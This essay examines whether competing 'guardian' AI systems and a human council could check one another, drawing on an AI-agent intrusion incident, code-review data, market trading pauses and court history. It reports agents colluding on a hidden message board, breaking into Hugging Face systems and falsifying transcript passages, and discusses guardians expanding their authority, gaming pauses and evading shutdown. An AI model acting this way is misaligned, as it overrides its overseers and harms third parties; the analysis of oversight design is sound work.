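| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to unexpected activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and begins containment. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |
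| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved, including one version that it had at first overlooked. |

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also sent three investigators to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The traffic lasted about five days, averaging roughly one message or file every six seconds. A person spending a minute on each would have needed about 29 40-hour weeks to read them all.

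Slow detection was only part of the problem, because staff also misjudged an alarm they already had. The June alert came two weeks before the attack, leaving ample time to stop the evaluation, but the staff who investigated it decided to let the evaluation run. They intervened on 5 July and blocked the routes they had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

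Speed mattered much more once the attack began. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI made the connection about nine days after the attack started, when it was already over. Wijk and colleagues report that activity fell on 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little that the agents could use. A council that met daily would have met at most once between the first successful intrusion and that decline.

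Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and had already replaced some when OpenAI got in touch, but it could not be sure of recalling every copy of the private files that the agents had taken. The delay also allowed a second failure on 19 July, when agents in a separate evaluation found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of OpenAI's software service.

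Noticing also depends on reliable records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. Working out what happened takes longer than stopping it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months.

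The incident is weak evidence about how guardian AIs would restrain one another. Nobody had designed these agents to check each other, and their cooperation is better evidence about collusion than about speed. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that it uses in its products. In its preliminary tests, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and it tested the reviewer after the incident. If the result is right, a check that could keep up with the agents already existed but was not switched on.

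### When reviewers cannot keep up

Software companies provide better data on what happens as a speed gap widens. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026, output per developer had reached 2.09 times the baseline.

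The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%.

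The usual measures of quality did not get worse. The company accepted about the same proportion of changes as before and did not reverse a larger proportion afterwards. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. People did more careful reviewing in total. The number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, if the percentages and the growth in volume share the same starting point.

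On the same assumption, though, the number of changes without a written human comment quadrupled, and the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. A steady acceptance rate reveals little if the reviewers have become more lenient. He and colleagues treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that their measures miss some defects and long-term maintenance problems. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no spending limits on AI tools.

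So review coped with ordinary mistakes, but mainly because machines took over much of it. That may be an acceptable trade for software, since programmers can often reverse a bad change by restoring the previous version. It would be more dangerous for guardians, because some of their errors would be permanent, and even a flat error rate produces more errors as the number of actions grows. If one action in a million were catastrophic, a guardian that took one action a day would probably not cause a catastrophe in a human lifetime. At one action a second, it would cause one about every 12 days on average.

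Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects, where code output was rising and human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. To slow the work to the speed of human understanding, they propose that an independent auditor choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to stop developing it until they could.

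This is still a proposal, but it improves on a fixed waiting period because work resumes only when somebody can show they understand it. Under this rule, the council would have to explain each stage of a guardian's plan before the next could begin, which might take far too long in an emergency.

### Pauses in financial markets

Financial markets have more experience with automatic pauses. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. According to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a retrospective by a financial industry body, the fall erased about $1 trillion in market value at one point. Most securities were trading at normal prices again by 3 pm.

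FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes the official account. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. At 2:45:28, the exchange automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Buyers then returned and prices began to recover, although the program kept running until 2:51.

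The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in saying so, and the order of events does not prove that the pause caused the recovery. The official report, CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, describes a separate crisis in individual stocks, which FOW dates to about 2:45, so pausing one market did not protect everything connected to it. The circuit breakers that could have halted the whole US stock market did not trip, according to excerpts from the report in Benzinga's *SEC Report*.

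Drum (2010), a journalist at Mother Jones, worried that "This stuff isn't even happening at human speeds anymore." A five-second pause could help the market because other traders, many of them using programs, were ready to place orders almost at once. A committee could not have used so short a pause. Briefly pausing a guardian would likewise help only if another fast guardian, or a prepared automatic rule, could use the pause.

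After the crash, US regulators introduced pauses for individual stocks. If a stock moves too far from its average price over the previous five minutes, typically by 5%, trading in it stops for five minutes. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compared trading under these rules with similar episodes from before they existed. Prices became more informative during a pause, but afterwards trading was more volatile and stocks were harder to buy and sell. The mere possibility of a pause also changed how traders behaved.

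Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found more favourable results on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, using data on the 500 most valuable firms from 2014 to 2021. Tokyo sets its limits in yen rather than percentages, so a limit of 30 yen is 3% of a 1,000-yen share price but 2% of a 1,500-yen price. Similar shocks can therefore pause trading in one stock but not another for reasons that have little to do with the companies, which makes the effect of the pause easier to isolate. Pauses reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. They helped less with volatile stocks that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling.

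Kasahara and Yamada think the studies disagree partly because Hautsch and Horvath compared two different periods, and the market may have changed in other ways between them. The pauses also differ. Tokyo's can end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive, and they tend to last longer when the imbalance is larger. Their median length is three minutes, and they occur mostly at the start of the day. So both studies may be right about their own markets. In Tokyo, the benefit came from traders who used the pause to place orders against the initial movement.

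The length of a pause also seems to matter. *NASDAQ Trading Halts* examined halts for company news and found that volatility rose to more than nine times normal when trading resumed after five minutes of quotations. The increase was much smaller when trading resumed the next day after 90 minutes of quotations. The halts may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that people need enough time to absorb new information.

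Traders who expect a halt may also rush to trade before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. Global Trading reports that the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' own industry body, found no sign of this before the US market-wide halts of March 2020, and that conditions generally improved afterwards. Kasahara and Yamada cite other studies that found the effect. A guardian that expected a pause might rush its most questionable actions, or keep each one just small enough to avoid triggering the pause.

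Markets can also cancel or reprice clearly mistaken trades, a remedy that guardians would often lack. Cancelling a trade undoes much of its harm, which gives the overseers more time to respond. After the crash, CME Group called for uniform standards for cancelling and repricing such trades.

### Delay and dispatch in the US Constitution

The US Constitution builds delay into lawmaking. After both chambers of Congress pass a bill, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or send it back, and the bill has no legal force in the meantime. So the president can respond before the law does any harm, however quickly Congress acts. But a court usually considers a law after it has taken effect, when some of the harm may be permanent.

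Alexander Hamilton defended this difference between the branches in *The Federalist 70* (March 1788). In a legislature, he wrote, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement encourages careful thought and restrains the majority. But he wanted a single president because one person could act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch", which he thought essential for defending the country against attack. He pointed out that the Roman republic had often turned to a dictator in a crisis. He also argued that a single executive would be easier to hold responsible, since several could hide their faults by blaming one another.

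Hamilton's position suggests slowing down decisions that create lasting powers while allowing existing decisions to be carried out quickly. The running example slows the first kind by leaving them to the council. But speed in carrying out decisions can also let one side dominate, as Posner and Vermeule argue has happened with the modern presidency.

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said that existing checks and balances had "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds and human capability levels". She doubted that they would automatically carry over to AI. Hadshar was mainly worried about small groups of people using large AI workforces to gain power, but her point applies to guardians too. Even Hamilton's energetic president needed many people to carry out an order, and they could question it, leak it or refuse. Relying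 on them slowed the executive down even when no rule required it to wait. A guardian that controlled machines directly would not face this delay, so the designers would have to impose one by rule.

### When waiting is more dangerous

A mandatory delay gives the other branches time to respond before an action takes effect, but it also gives the threat time to grow. If a rogue AI system doubles its number of copies every ten minutes, it will have 64 times as many after an hour's delay. By contrast, if a laboratory needs another week to grow a dangerous virus, an hour makes almost no difference.

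Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 urgent plans are sound and 5 are badly wrong, and that an hour's delay lets the watching guardians stop 4 of the 5. If each wrong plan would do 100 units of harm, the delay prevents 400 units, so it is worthwhile only if waiting does less than about 4.2 units of harm for each sound plan. If each wrong plan would do 10,000 units of permanent harm, that limit rises to about 421 units. If the watching guardians cannot understand the plans, they stop none of them, and the delay only does harm.

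The waiting period should therefore be longer when an action would be hard to undo and shorter when the threat is growing quickly, rather than the same for every plan. A guardian might be allowed to take a temporary action at once but have to wait before taking a permanent one. For example, the enforcement guardian could disconnect a data centre immediately, and the equipment would reconnect it after an hour unless a watching guardian agreed to an extension. If nobody responded, the action would end, whereas under a rule that lets plans go ahead unless someone blocks them, a lack of response would allow the action.

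Under this arrangement, an action that looks temporary may still do permanent harm. Disconnecting a hospital for an hour, for example, could kill people. The enforcement guardian could also declare one emergency after another and keep the same building offline for months. A limit on repeated emergency actions would help, as long as the guardian could not avoid it by describing each emergency as a new one.

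Some emergencies would leave no reversible option. If a virus were about to escape from a laboratory, the only choices might be to destroy the building or risk a pandemic. Because there would be only minutes to act, the council would have to decide beforehand which irreversible acts the enforcement guardian may take without asking. A watching guardian that ran fast enough could still use a pause of a few seconds to check that the enforcement guardian had targeted the right building.

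## How would one guardian come to outweigh the rest?

Suppose the three guardians in the running example start out evenly matched. They run equally fast, reason equally well and can block one another's plans. The balance could still shift, because their duties differ in kind and breadth, they depend on computing power that someone has to allocate, and they may improve at different rates.

The arguments about work, duties and computing power rest mainly on the running example and constitutional history. But AI companies and outside researchers have published some data on rates of improvement.

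### Power to act

Only the enforcement guardian can act on machines, so it would have a large advantage if the rules that bind it broke down. It could slow the network link that carries the biological guardian's data. The biological guardian would then have to ask the council for help, possibly over the same network.

One guardian could also build up an advantage through approved work. Suppose it carries out 500 operations in its first year, and after one in ten of them the council lets it keep a password or a remote switch in case the threat returns. By the end of the year it has lasting, lawful access to 50 sites, while the guardians watching it have gained only more reports.

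Reporting gives the watching guardians some power. The enforcement guardian may act only on a report, so they choose its targets. If nobody else understood viruses well enough to question the biological guardian, it could have almost any laboratory shut down by reporting it as dangerous. But this power lasts only while the enforcement guardian obeys the rule about reports.

### Duties without clear limits

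Suppose the AI-development guardian's charter tells it to "prevent AI catastrophe", while the biological guardian's tells it to check DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences. Anyone can see where the biological guardian's duty ends. The AI-development guardian could extend its own duty by a series of reasonable steps:

1. It inspects data centres, because dangerous AI systems need a great deal of computing power.
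2. It tracks chip sales, because a developer might hide a data centre.
3. It reads unpublished research, because a better method might let someone build a dangerous system with fewer chips.
4. It asks to inspect the other guardians and retrain them if necessary, because they are very capable AI systems and could cause a catastrophe themselves.

The last step would give the guardian power over the branches meant to check it. The council might find the request hard to refuse, since a malfunctioning enforcement guardian would indeed be an AI catastrophe. Madison thought legislatures could encroach more easily because their powers were hard to define, and a vague charter would give a guardian the same advantage.

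Narrow duties are harder to interpret broadly, but they leave gaps. A guardian that only checks sequences against a list will miss a virus that isn't on it. If the council responded by telling the biological guardian to "prevent pandemics", that guardian could start to expand its authority too. It might claim a say over AI research because AI can help people design viruses. Another guardian with broad duties would at least have a competing claim to authority over the same areas, but guardians with narrow duties would provide much less competition.

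### Control of computing power

State legislatures could pressure judges because they controlled judges' pay, and guardians would similarly depend on computing power. Suppose the council asks the AI-development guardian to divide the available chips among the three guardians, since it already knows where the chips are. The biological guardian needs 10,000 chips to study a complicated plan within the hour of notice it receives. If it gets only 5,000 and the work takes twice as long, its right to block the plan will expire before it finishes. Its formal authority would be the same, and the AI-development guardian may have a plausible reason for the cut, such as an urgent search for a rogue system.

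A guardian could also gain resources by appearing successful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop in AI companies, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the AI better still. The paper notes that outside investors, rather than revenue, have paid for most of the companies' spending, so expectations matter as much as results. Like those investors, the council would allocate resources based partly on expectations. If the enforcement guardian stopped two attacks in a year and the biological guardian found no threats, the council might move chips to the enforcement guardian, even if there had been no biological threats to find.

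Dependence can also arise without a formal budget. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before other systems exploit them. If one company's AI, such as Anthropic's Claude, became far better than the rest, the post warns, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Similarly, a biological guardian that needed the enforcement guardian to defend its servers would have a reason not to offend it.

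### What a lead of a few months is worth

A guardian that could improve itself, or direct research into AI, might pull away from the others. In the example this is most likely to be the AI-development guardian, because it sees the methods of every laboratory it inspects. If capability doubles every d months, and a rival follows the same path L months behind, then

leader's capability / rival's capability = 2^(L/d).

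| Doubling time (d) | Ratio with a 4-month lag | Ratio with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 months | 4 | 11 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the doubling time for the length of task that AI can complete at roughly four months, down from seven. A four-month lead therefore now means completing tasks twice as long as a rival can, up from 1.5 times as long. Planned Obsolescence makes the same argument about AI companies. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company only a few months ahead could soon have far more powerful systems than its competitors.

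The ratio compares whatever quantity is doubling. For task length, a ratio of 2 might mean the leader can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours as reliably as its rival completes 8-hour tasks. It doesn't mean the leader is twice as strong or twice as likely to win a contest. Both guardians will probably find a hidden clause that would take a skilled person one hour to find, but the leader has a much better chance of finding one that would take 12 hours.

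For the same reason, the ratio does not convert into a gap in Elo ratings. An Elo gap comes from the results of contests at a particular task, and the formula includes no contest results.

The formula also takes the lag as given. If the guardians start level and improve at the same rate, L is zero and the ratio stays at 1, however fast they improve. A gap can open only if one of them improves faster than the others. If one guardian doubled its capability every two months and the others every four, after a year it would have grown 64-fold and the others eightfold, so it would be eight times as capable as each of them.

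Such a lead could also be temporary. Suppose two guardians both double in strength every four months, and one is four months ahead, so it is twice as strong. The leader finds a way to double every month, but exhausts it after four months and returns to its old pace. It is now 16 times as strong as its rival. The rival then discovers the same method, and four months later the leader is again only twice as strong. But the leader has spent more than five months at least four times as strong as its rival, which may be long enough to take powers that it can keep after the rival has caught up.

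### How far apart are today's developers?

The leading AI companies' models have similar scores on public measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that in March 2026 the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 Elo points on the Arena leaderboard. Anthropic's model led OpenAI's by 22 points, so voters would prefer it about 53% of the time. But models that voters like equally might differ greatly in their ability to break into a network.

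The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its data from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so even the order is doubtful. These scores are also weak evidence about systems that companies use internally before releasing them, or never release.

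The gap is wider between closed models, which their developers keep to themselves, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind. Its later estimates, some of them listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, range from four to seven months:

| Measure | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
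| ECI | October 2025 | 3 months, or 7 points |
| ECI | May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These are different tests, so the table does not show a steadily widening gap. The cyber result is the most relevant to the enforcement guardian, whose strength depends on controlling machines. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3, the leading open model on the cyber index, could still do harm despite being half a year behind. It could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

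Public tests may underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compared them with private tests. If a four-month lag were really eight months, the ratio at a four-month doubling time would be 4 instead of 2. The post adds that private testers sometimes run open models through outside providers, which may make the models perform worse and exaggerate the gap.

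A lag in months can also be misleading because it measures how recently the leaders were at the follower's level, and the follower could take much longer to reach the leaders' current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model by then had scored 60.

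### Is AI research speeding itself up?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude at least "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the figures on its internal records, including Slack messages.

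These figures describe who does the work, not how fast it goes. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and gain little speed if the remaining tasks held everything else up. Anthropic had been more cautious about speed. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

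METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test results had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though METR was very unsure of that share.

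The two findings do not necessarily conflict. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared the growth of capability with an earlier period. METR's range also extends well below 2. METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But METR may have underestimated future progress if AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

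Even a genuine doubling of speed would not show that AI progress had become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues use that term for progress that keeps accelerating even if human labour, computing power for training and other outside inputs stop growing. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms, but the remaining improvements also become harder to find. In their model, the loop sustains itself if

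return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. On a scale based on the ECI, they put the effect of better algorithms on capability at about 6.5. The effect of capability on research effort must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

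Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% a point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. A rate of 15% a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold, and they think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

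But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the latest points to be worth more than the earlier ones, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A guardian could also pull ahead without it. If AI only sped up everyone's research, the doubling time could still fall, and an existing lag would then mean a larger gap in strength.

The time between improvements also affects how quickly one guardian could outgrow the others. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models growth as depending on the strength of the feedback, the rising difficulty of further progress, and the delay before an improvement makes research more productive. If a guardian needed six months to train, test and deploy each successor, the others would have time to respond, because it could complete only two rounds a year, compared with 52 if each took a week.

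### Why the gaps might stay small

A leading guardian might keep its methods secret, just as an AI company might keep its best model for its own use, and this could make it harder for rivals to catch up by copying. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's report partly on the grounds that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This suggests that a rival could adopt at least some of the methods once it knew about them. Guardians that had to share their methods would probably stay closer in strength.

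One developer could also keep the guardians similar in strength by building all three and updating them on the same day, so that none gained a lead from a newer model. But the guardians would be more likely to share blind spots, and the developer would have power over all of them without being one of the branches.

Limits on computing power might halt a leader's progress even if its algorithms kept improving. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power available for training. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. New chips may also be hard to put to use, since local opposition helped end at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

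Progress could also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. If two stages of training each use half of the computing power, overall efficiency can at most double no matter how much AI improves the first stage, because the second still uses as much computing power as before.

A shortage of chips would make runaway self-improvement less likely, but it would not necessarily keep the guardians equal. If chips limited everyone's progress, the guardian with the most chips could stay ahead, and the struggle to control their allocation would become more important.

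Followers have so far kept pace with the leaders but haven't caught up. Open models were still only about four months behind on the ECI in May 2026, after a year of rapid progress by closed models. But Stanford HAI reports that the lead of the best closed model on the Arena leaderboard grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. Even with a constant lag, the leader's strength would grow relative to the followers' if the doubling time kept falling.

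The case for a runaway guardian depends on the lag lasting while progress speeds up, and on the leader improving at the tasks that would decide a conflict. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress is more likely to begin in areas where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Such progress would help a guardian break into machines more than persuade the council. The case for small gaps depends on methods spreading about as fast as the leader can invent new ones, and on no guardian controlling the supply of chips.

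It may be hard to tell in advance which case is right. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand, and that public evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. The council would have a similar problem if it relied mainly on the AI-development guardian for information about AI progress, including that guardian's own progress.

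## Can a weak branch still restrain strong ones, and could humans be that branch?

Courts are the strongest counterexample to the idea that mutual restraint requires rough parity. In *The Federalist 78* (28 May 1788), Alexander Hamilton wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". Judges need the executive's help to enforce their rulings. Hamilton concluded that the judiciary was by far the weakest branch and could never successfully attack the other two. He still expected judges to refuse to apply unconstitutional laws, and he thought legislators would moderate unjust bills if they expected the courts to object.

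Hamilton wanted to protect this weak branch by giving judges permanent tenure, because judges with temporary appointments would try to please whoever could reappoint them. He thought the courts could threaten the people's general liberty only if they joined forces with another branch, in which case they might approve what they were supposed to stop.

A human council overseeing much more capable guardians would be in a similar position. Whether it could restrain them depends on why powerful governments obey courts and whether guardians would have the same reasons.

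### When governments obey and when they resist

Presidents have sometimes obeyed the US Supreme Court even when obeying did them great harm. *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis* (Baude, Bray and Levy, 2026) gives two examples. Harry Truman privately denounced the 1952 ruling against his seizure of the steel mills but complied. In 1974 Richard Nixon complied with an order to hand over White House tapes, which led to his resignation.

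Other administrations resisted. Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce an 1832 ruling against the state of Georgia, and Abraham Lincoln's officials refused to cooperate when the chief justice questioned a man's detention. Baude and colleagues cite a July 2025 Washington Post count which found that the second Trump administration had been accused of defying or frustrating the courts in about a third of the lawsuits it had lost (57 of 165). These accusations are not proof, and some of the disputes are about what an order meant. Baude and colleagues still think the general picture is right, though they note that Adrian Vermeule disagrees.

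In one of these disputes, the government both resisted and complied. Officials wrongly deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, and the courts told the government to facilitate his release. Senior officials said repeatedly that he would never come back, but in June 2025 the government brought him back to face criminal charges. A Justice Department official also insisted that the administration had always complied with court orders. Baude and colleagues, whose account ends in October 2025, consider this a gross overstatement, but also an admission that open defiance would be improper.

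Courts have little power to punish a government that disobeys them. A judge can hold an official in contempt, but federal prosecutors work for the executive, and the president can pardon the offence. *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo, 2018) examined thousands of court opinions to find out what happens when federal agencies disobey court orders. According to The Regulatory Review's *Achieving Agency Compliance* (2017), Parrillo found more than 80 opinions with a contempt finding against an agency or its officials. Judges tried to fine an agency in only 12 cases, and higher courts consistently blocked the fines.

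Parrillo concludes that contempt findings deter officials even without penalties, because the findings are shameful. He quotes a 1985 report which said that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency took the threat "quite seriously and personally, even though the threat is not real." But he also found that judges struggle to tell whether an agency that asks for more time needs it. They often grant one extension after another, and one judge spent six years getting a health agency to send patients clearer notices.

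Such problems are most common when a court orders an agency to act rather than stop. This suggests that a weak branch can forbid more easily than it can command, so a human council would probably have more success blocking guardians' plans than directing their work.

A record of being obeyed can also make a court look stronger than it is. Vanberg (2009), in *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency*, points out that most courts have few ways to force compliance. His book on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court finds that the governing majority's interests, public opinion and the transparency of politics strongly influence what the judges decide. Scholars think several US rulings in Franklin Roosevelt's favour partly reflected doubts that he would have obeyed rulings against him. Guardians could likewise have obeyed a council every time because it never refused them anything important.

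### Where a court's strength comes from

*Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) reviews research on why governments accept rulings they dislike. One explanation is that voters punish defiance. People who respect a court as an institution may accept decisions they oppose, and a government that attacks the court can lose their support. A study of high courts in 18 European countries found that courts build this respect by winning over different groups over time. South Africa's constitutional court did so early on by striking down both apartheid laws and laws passed by the new African National Congress government.

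Politicians may also protect a court because they expect to need it. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg describes courts as insurance for parties that might lose power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a governing party would gain 10 by defying a ruling but lose 40 if it were later in opposition without a working court. Obeying is worthwhile if the party thinks it has more than a 25% chance of losing power, so a party that expects to govern forever doesn't have this reason to obey.

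A court ruling can also help people act together. When people have only private opinions about whether a president has gone too far, each may wait for somebody else to object, and a ruling gives them a common signal. The same need for a common answer can make people accept a ruling they hate. On one account, Al Gore's supporters accepted the Supreme Court ruling that decided the 2000 presidential election for George W. Bush partly because they feared that undermining the court would lead to disorder.

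Rulings also need officials to carry them out. Even a powerful president who wants to ignore a court has to find officials willing to do what the court has forbidden, and those officials can refuse. Parrillo's evidence suggests that many officials care about being seen to obey the law.

In all these explanations, the court depends on voters, rival politicians and officials, who together can deter defiance. Courts therefore show that the branch that rules on a dispute can be weak, but not that restraint can work without anyone strong enough to impose it. If the executive could defeat everyone who might support the court, the court would have no effective support.

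### Poland and Israel

Two recent conflicts show how courts gain and lose this support. Poland's Law and Justice party won a parliamentary majority in October 2015. The previous government had just tried to fill five seats on the Constitutional Tribunal, including two that would not become vacant until after it left office. The new government responded by filling all five itself. The tribunal ruled that the old government was entitled to fill three of the seats and the new government the other two.

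The government delayed publishing the rulings, and the tribunal's head refused to seat the three extra judges, which left 12 judges out of 15. Parliament then required at least 13 to hear a case. The 12 judges struck down this law without applying it to themselves, and the government refused to print their decision in the official gazette. When the head's term ended, about a year after the struggle began, his successor seated the three judges and the tribunal fell under government control.

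The government won without using force, through appointments, procedural rules and control of the gazette. Versteeg also explains that the tribunal had so little support because Law and Justice saw it as the opposition's court, and the party's popularity rose during the conflict, from 37% of the vote to as much as 47% in some polls.

In January 2023, Israel's government announced a plan to weaken the courts. Protests lasted more than 29 weeks, and hundreds of thousands of people went on strike. In July, parliament barred judges from using unreasonableness as a ground for overturning decisions by the government or its ministers. The Supreme Court struck down this law 8–7 in January 2024, and the government let the ruling stand.

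The government has since tried to gain control of the court through appointments. The justice minister delayed the choice of a new court president for 15 months, and a deadlock over candidates left three seats empty. A 2025 law gave politicians more control over the selection of judges. So the government may still gain control of the court, even though the court won the case.

These two cases cannot prove that public support made the difference, because the countries differ in many other ways. It is also easy to assume in hindsight that the court that survived had more support. But the cases fit Versteeg's broader conclusion that courts can do little to protect themselves once a determined majority attacks them.

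### Could a human council borrow strength too?

Guardians do not face elections, so a council would need someone other than voters to punish a guardian that defied it. The other guardians could do this, as could the people who run power stations, networks and data centres, and the council's ruling would be their signal to act together. For example, if the enforcement guardian ignored the council's ruling on the internet exchange, the watching guardians could withhold their signatures from all its later plans.

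The guardians might also value the council as insurance. The AI-development guardian might help enforce a ruling for the biological guardian because it could need the same protection next month. This motive applies only to a guardian that might lose a future dispute. If the enforcement guardian could defeat the other two together, it would not need a neutral judge.

A weak human branch could therefore rely on rough parity among the guardians. The council could be much weaker than any of them as long as no guardian could overpower the rest. It would also have to avoid always favouring the same guardian, or the others would have little reason to defend it. As in the coalition model, this works only if the guardians care about losing.

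The council would have more trouble finding an equivalent of the officials who carry out court rulings, because a guardian that controls machines directly needs few people to cooperate. As people hand over more work to machines, they will have fewer chances to refuse.

The council would also need some powers of its own.

### Control of hardware and electricity

Guardian AIs run on computers that need electricity. Someone who can cut the electricity can stop a guardian without understanding its reasoning or winning an argument with it. This makes a physical switch the simplest form of control humans could hold.

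The switch is a real check only if the guardian cannot:

- run on machines that the council does not control
- find another source of electricity
- stop the order from reaching the people at the switch, or convince them that it is fake
- make itself so necessary that the council dares not turn it off

Keeping track of every copy is already difficult. When OpenAI shut down the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, it at first missed one version. A capable guardian that wanted to survive would be much harder to find.

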